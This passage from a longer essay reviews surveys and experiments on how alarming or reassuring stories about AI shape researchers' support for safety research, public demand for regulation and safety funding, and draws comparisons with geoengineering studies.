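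The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. Answers to a typical statement had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so the standard error of the difference between two groups' final scores would be

1.2 × √(1/22 + 1/22) ≈ 0.36 points.

An experiment of that size would reliably detect only a difference of about one point or more on the five-point scale, which is a large effect to expect from five minutes of reading. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading is more sensitive but could still miss a small change.

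None of the passages was reassuring, either, so the experiment could show whether a warning makes experts more worried, but not whether a comforting story makes them less worried. To find out whether unfamiliarity keeps researchers away from safety, someone could offer a longer course to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers, then compare what the two halves were working on two years later.

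### Seven in ten want more safety research

Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions several times, including how much society should prioritise safety research relative to how much it does now. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare the answers from three surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The last column gives the year by which the researchers, taken together, saw an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

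| Survey | Answered the safety question | Wanted more priority | Even chance of such machines by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 167 | 49% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 263 | 68% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 1,329 | 70% | 2047 |

Chance differences in who answered could easily explain the two-point rise after 2022, but the rise between 2016 and 2022 is too large for that. AI Impacts also reports that in both 2022 and 2023, a third of the researchers wanted safety work to get "much more" priority, more than double the share in 2016.

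Researchers' support for safety research rose mostly before their forecasts for advanced AI shortened. Between 2016 and 2022, support rose by 19 points while the forecast date hardly changed. In the following year, which included the release of ChatGPT, the forecast date moved 13 years closer, but support barely rose. If researchers had withheld support mainly because they thought advanced AI was far away, support should have risen most when the forecast shortened. Different people answered each time, so this isn't conclusive, but it suggests that many researchers came to support safety research for other reasons.

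The question defined safety research broadly, with examples that included work on making algorithms easier to interpret, policy research on spreading AI's benefits, and research on long-term existential risks. Half of the 2023 respondents also saw an example about reducing bias, which made no difference to their answers. A researcher who wanted more work on fairness and none on superintelligence could have answered "much more", so 70% is an upper limit on support for more research in the narrow sense.

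The question is about a change from the present level, so its meaning also shifts as the field grows. Safety's share of conference papers was five times as high in 2023 as in 2019. If researchers had wanted a fixed amount of safety work, fewer should have asked for more as that share rose. Either the amount they wanted grew at least as fast as the field, or they hadn't noticed the growth.

*FAQ* (Grace, 2025) gives good reasons to doubt that the results were distorted much by worried researchers being keener to reply. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. Of those invited, 15% took part, and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of superhuman AI gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or something similar, the same as the whole group. An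 early version of the survey paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported somewhat higher numbers among people who had thought about the risks more, so familiarity and concern are linked here too, but too weakly to account for the median.

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. Grace described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, but they don't appear to have come out by late 2026, so there is no later figure on whether demand for safety research kept rising once the field itself began growing quickly.

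### Wanting the work and doing it

The researchers who wanted more safety research didn't generally think it was the best use of a researcher's time. In their survey, Grace and colleagues summarised Russell's warning that advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But respondents didn't generally rate working on it today as more valuable than working on other problems.

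That answer is close to the "far away" story, but someone who thinks the problem is urgent and can't see how to make progress on it could give the same answer, and the survey doesn't distinguish between the two. On another question, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. A researcher can believe this and still want the field to spend more on safety.

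Researchers could sincerely want more safety work without doing it themselves, so the gap between 70% and 1.5% doesn't show hypocrisy either. If every researcher in 2023 had wanted twice as much safety work, the conferences would have needed three safety papers in every hundred instead of 1.5, and the other 97 could have stayed on other subjects.

In the interviews, 41 researchers said how they would like their colleagues' attitudes to AI to change. The most common wish, from 18 of them, was that colleagues would care more about ethics or safety. But if each researcher waits for others to take up the work, a field can be short of people even though nearly everyone in it agrees that it should be larger. Interested researchers said they lacked posts and specific problems to work on. Correcting a reassuring story wouldn't provide either, but funders can help by paying for posts and writing down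 problems.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the newest survey of experts, points to a similar division of labour. In late 2025, 272 international experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They judged that 18 had more than a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. The bar for a catastrophe was fairly low, since $100 billion in losses would count even if nobody died. The experts gave most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. A university researcher could agree with all of that, be very worried about AI, and still think that dealing with the risks is someone else's job.

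## Can a story be shown to crowd out concern or money?

Reading a comforting text about AI can slightly lower people's demand for government action, at least for a while. There is no comparable evidence that such texts reduce funding for safety research. The best-known experiments tested the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, and found no consistent sign of it.

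### Alarm and present harms

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were British and the rest American.

The experiments randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines on one of three topics: AI as a catastrophic risk, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the writing quality similar across groups, ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated catastrophic risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI could cause each one, how likely it was within ten years and how much it would matter.

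The alarming headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third.

If alarm also distracted people, their ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. In one result, from the second experiment, people who read about catastrophe did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions across the three experiments, and about three of 69 tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the fall just missed statistical significance.

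In the third and largest experiment, the same rating rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.29 points either way, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. The third experiment wasn't an exact repeat of the second, because half the people in the second were British and everyone in the third was American.

Emma Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". This cautious claim is about as much as a study using five headlines and a questionnaire can establish.

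*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that people should have expected this, because learning about one danger from AI seldom makes its other dangers look smaller. The first experiment gives this some support, since the catastrophe headlines also raised people's belief that AI could cause immediate harm, by 0.18 points, though the effect was weaker in the third experiment. The commentary also credits Arvind Narayanan, of *AI as Normal Technology*, with publicly changing his mind.

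If worries about AI do rise together, they may also fall together. Someone who hears that superintelligence is a fantasy might become less worried about biased algorithms too, which would surprise the critics who call it a fantasy to draw attention to those algorithms. But the commentary makes an exception for money, because anyone with a fixed budget for reducing harm has to choose which dangers to spend it on, however many they believe in.

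### What good news does

In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, the closest thing to a test of reassurance was having one group read about AI's benefits. Some participants were also asked whether they supported a petition for responsible AI development, whether they would sign it and whether they favoured rules for AI. Hoes and Gilardi don't report how reading about the benefits affected any of those answers. They give effect sizes only for the alarming headlines, and they show the benefits group only in a chart of how people rated AI's risks and benefits. The data are public, so someone could calculate the missing effects.

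Good news about AI is also an imperfect substitute for a claim that AI is safe, because a reader who learns that AI can spot tumours might conclude that it is powerful enough to worry about.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports how optimism about AI affects people's policy views. It draws on a late-2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a statement in which an invented politician said that AI and automation would raise productivity and create jobs. Others read a pessimistic statement, a balanced one or nothing.

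Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The optimistic statement lowered that share by 2.6 percentage points, or about one supporter in 25. This drop came entirely from people who had been pessimistic beforehand. The pessimistic statement raised the share by 6.7 points.

The optimistic statement also made people 3 points less willing to sign a petition, but the balanced statement lowered willingness by 3.5 points, so reassurance may not have caused the drop. Willingness was also a poor guide to action, since almost 43% of the sample said they would sign one of the petitions on offer and about 3% did. When 2,991 of the participants answered a second survey a couple of months later, Battiston and colleagues found no remaining effect on their policy preferences.

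All of this concerned jobs, and people may treat the risk of losing control of AI differently. But an experiment on AI's energy use suggests a more general pattern. For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) told some of their 2,142 American participants that AI saves energy and others that it wastes it. Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100.

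| Outcome | Effect of good news | Effect of bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI helps the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

People's beliefs changed about five times as much as their support for regulation. The abstract lists lower support for regulation among the effects of good news, but the combined result is not statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the version attributed to a journalist had a significant effect. A comforting story could therefore change many people's view of AI with little effect on what they want done about it.

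The subsidy result also raises the possibility that good news about AI persuades people to spend more on it, which would widen the gap between capabilities and safety without taking anything away from safety.

### Does it help to call AI a tool?

Critics of human-like language about AI often assume that plainer words would give people a calmer and more accurate view of it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 815 Americans. The researchers took published articles about language models and recommendation systems and made two versions of each. One version said that nobody understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody understood the mechanisms behind them.

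The choice of words made little or no difference. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including worry about losing control of AI, and was inconclusive on the other. Another 97 of the 815 people read unedited warnings about catastrophe. Afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, so a single reading session can change people's minds, but the evidence on whether they worried more about losing control was inconclusive.

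This is evidence against a weak form of the tool AI story, in which the word "tool" alone reassures people. Hou and colleagues kept the content of the two versions the same, and neither told readers that AI has no goals and so can't turn against them, so the study didn't test that argument.

Two other projects looked at whether people think AI has a mind. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes an experiment in which 470 people either watched a video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. The researchers asked them about mental capacities but not about rules or spending. In a pilot for FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), 250 people each read one of five definitions of AI. One of the two most effective definitions described AI as a computer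 process for finding patterns in data, and the other said that AI finds patterns but has no awareness. People who read either of these talked less about AI as sentient.

The second definition is close to the autocomplete claim, but the FrameWorks Institute wanted a definition to use in messages about how AI spreads bias. A listener who learns that AI only finds patterns may stop fearing that it will rebel and start asking who chose the data.

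The public is hardly complacent about AI now. In a poll of American voters, the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* found that 36% saw AI as a big threat, 35% as concerning, and 8% as exciting.

General unease doesn't translate easily into pressure for alignment research, however. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans to pick the most and least compelling of 18 warnings about AI. Warnings about jobs and children ranked highest, and warnings about extinction ranked lowest. The method only ranks messages against each other, so the extinction warnings may still have persuaded some people. The researchers work for campaigning and communications organisations, and they tested no reassuring messages. But if few people would write to their representative about extinction anyway, a reassuring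 story can't reduce public pressure by much.

### The same question about the climate

Climate researchers have worked on a similar problem for longer. Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight or by removing carbon dioxide from the air. Some scientists worried that even discussing it would make people less willing to cut emissions.

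Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) tested this with real money in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*. More than 650 people could pay to cut carbon emissions, and those who first learned about aerosol injection paid more than the others. The data suggested that they saw the technique as a threat, and perhaps as a sign of how serious climate change had become.

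Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues got a different result in *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies* (2017), with 984 American adults. Reading about some ways of removing carbon dioxide, including machines that filter it from the air, made climate change seem less threatening. People who felt less threatened were less supportive of policies to cut emissions. In some cases, other reactions to the text partly offset this. Reading about planting forests didn't lower the sense of threat.

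The two results are compatible if the effect depends on how safe the remedy sounds, since dimming the sun is more frightening than using a machine to clean the air. By analogy, the merger story might increase support for safety research, because many people would find a future of brain implants alarming, while the tool AI story might reduce support. This is a guess based on a loose comparison. People who read about geoengineering still hear that climate change is a serious problem, but according to several of the reassuring stories about AI, there isn't much of a problem to solve.

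The climate experiments also offer a better method than most of the AI experiments. A researcher could give machine-learning students or regular charity donors a reassuring text about AI, then let them divide real money between alignment research and other causes. The closest test on specialists, the reading experiment in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, involved no money.

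### After the alarm of 2023

Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, looked for evidence of distraction outside the laboratory. In the spring of 2023, the pause letter and the statement on extinction came out, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI. Late that year, Grunewald asked whether people working on present harms had lost anything because of these events.

AI's present harms hadn't lost the attention of American politicians. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as catastrophic risks, and members of Congress had introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. Britain's AI Safety Summit was some evidence of crowding out, because three of its four discussions of risk covered subjects related to extinction. On Twitter, prominent critics of present harms seemed to gain followers faster than before.

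Their funding hadn't collapsed either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 to spend over five years. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, which raised the yearly amount from about $114,000 to $443,000. The large foundation pledge that November also went to work on present harms. But grants take months to arrange, so some of these decisions may have come before the alarm, as Grunewald acknowledged.

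The most ambitious part of the analysis used Google searches since January 2022. ChatGPT made people search for everything to do with AI, so a simple comparison would show interest in extinction and interest in bias rising together. Grunewald tried to remove this common cause with a model of roughly this form:

interest in a topic = a × interest in extinction + b × interest in AI + everything else

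The model tests whether people searched less for a topic such as algorithmic bias when they searched more for extinction, comparing periods when they were equally interested in AI in general. If they did, *a* is negative. But *a* shows cause and effect only if nothing in "everything else" affects both kinds of search, which is almost certainly false. For example, a televised hearing in which one witness warns of extinction and another complains about copyright would raise both, hiding any drop caused by distraction. Grunewald said that the model was inaccurate and the evidence weak.

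The model covered 14 subjects, people and organisations, and showed no clear effect for ten of them. When searches for extinction rose by a typical amount, searches for copyright tended to fall by 0.3 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the usual size of a swing) and searches for AI ethics by 0.1. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League tended to rise by 0.3, and searches for Emily Bender, known for the phrase "stochastic parrots", by 0.4.

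Grunewald also tested the model on people who warn about extinction, since interest in the danger should increase interest in them. The estimated effect was positive for Stuart Russell and three others, but −0.1 for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. That error is as large as the apparent fall in interest in AI ethics, so the fall is weak evidence.

### Turning the test round

The same method could test reassuring stories. The model would replace searches for extinction with searches for phrases such as "stochastic parrot" or "AI hype". The outcomes would be searches for AI alignment, the number of safety papers or the size of grants. A negative *a* would suggest that the stories drew people away from safety.

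It would be a weak test, mainly because the same events produce reassurance and alarm. Here are two months with invented numbers, in which the story always drives away a fifth of the interest in safety:

| | Quiet month | Month with a major AI release |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for the reassuring story | 100 | 200 |
| Searches for safety if the story didn't exist | 100 | 200 |
| Searches for safety that the story prevents | 20 | 40 |
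| Searches for safety that Google records | 80 | 160 |

Google's records would show the reassuring story and interest in safety doubling together, and a careless analyst would conclude that reassurance is good for safety. Adjusting for general interest in AI can correct this mistake only if the story sometimes spreads for reasons unrelated to AI news, and often it doesn't. People who think the alarm is exaggerated tend to say so when alarm is greatest, as Oren Etzioni did in 2016, so reassurance is partly a result of interest in safety.

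The stories are also hard to measure. Search data can track interest in a distinctive phrase like "stochastic parrot", but hardly anyone who believes that a person will stay in charge types that belief into a search engine.

Grants would be an even worse outcome measure than searches, because there are few yearly totals and a single award can dominate a year's total. An analyst would also have to guess how long a story takes to affect a budget. With so few totals and so many possible delays, at least one delay would probably produce a negative *a* by chance.

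A better design would compare people who were exposed to a reassuring story with people who weren't, for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, if a newspaper chain had printed a reassuring column about superintelligence in only half of its cities because the others were short of space, researchers could compare later donations to AI safety charities from the two sets of cities. But most of the readers would be small donors, who supply little of the field's money.

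### From the public to a few dozen grant-makers

Even a perfect experiment on the public would be hard to apply to the people who control safety funding, because there are so few of them. To detect a change of 2.6 points from a starting level of 64%, with the usual 80% chance of success, an experiment needs roughly

16 × 0.64 × 0.36 / 0.026² ≈ 5,450 people in each group.

The Counterfactual estimates that the field has at most about 60 grantmakers. Even if all of them took part in an experiment in which half read a reassuring text and half did not, it would reliably detect only a difference of about 35 points or more. A story could therefore change the minds of several important funders, and the result could still look like chance.

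Money is even more concentrated than staff. Coefficient Giving alone gave about $400 million in 2025. If a story had a 2.6% chance of persuading it to abandon AI safety, the average loss would be

0.026 × $400m = $10.4m a year,

but no year would ever show a loss of $10.4 million. It would show a loss of nothing or of $400 million. Averages describe a large public well because individual surprises cancel out, and with one dominant funder they don't.

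Grant-makers also read differently from people in a paid survey. They may study a question for months, and colleagues and applicants will tell them what is wrong with their reasoning. The effect of a comforting text could therefore wear off even faster than it did in the surveys. It could also wear off more slowly if a funder has defended the argument in public, as Karnofsky has.

Specialists also start from different opinions than the public does. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a comparison in which American voters rated large-scale risks from AI as more likely and more serious than AI experts did. A funder who relies on expert advice could therefore be less worried than voters, regardless of press coverage.

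Stories may also influence an institution without lowering anyone's concern. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms. The same could happen to alignment. If a foundation's directors think advanced AI is far away and set up programmes on jobs, schools and elections, applicants with an alignment project will have nowhere to send it. The staff may later become worried about superintelligence and still receive no proposals on it.

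Public opinion matters more for government money, since politicians have to win votes. But as Trippenbach and colleagues point out, voters rank AI low among the problems they care about, and officials and organised interests have more say on such issues. Those officials may also misjudge how reassurance affects everyone else. In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*, Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) had groups play a game in which one player, the policymaker, could use geoengineering, while the others decided how much to pay towards preventing a climate disaster. The others kept paying when the policymaker used geoengineering, but policymakers had expected them to stop and so tended to avoid using it, which left everybody worse off.
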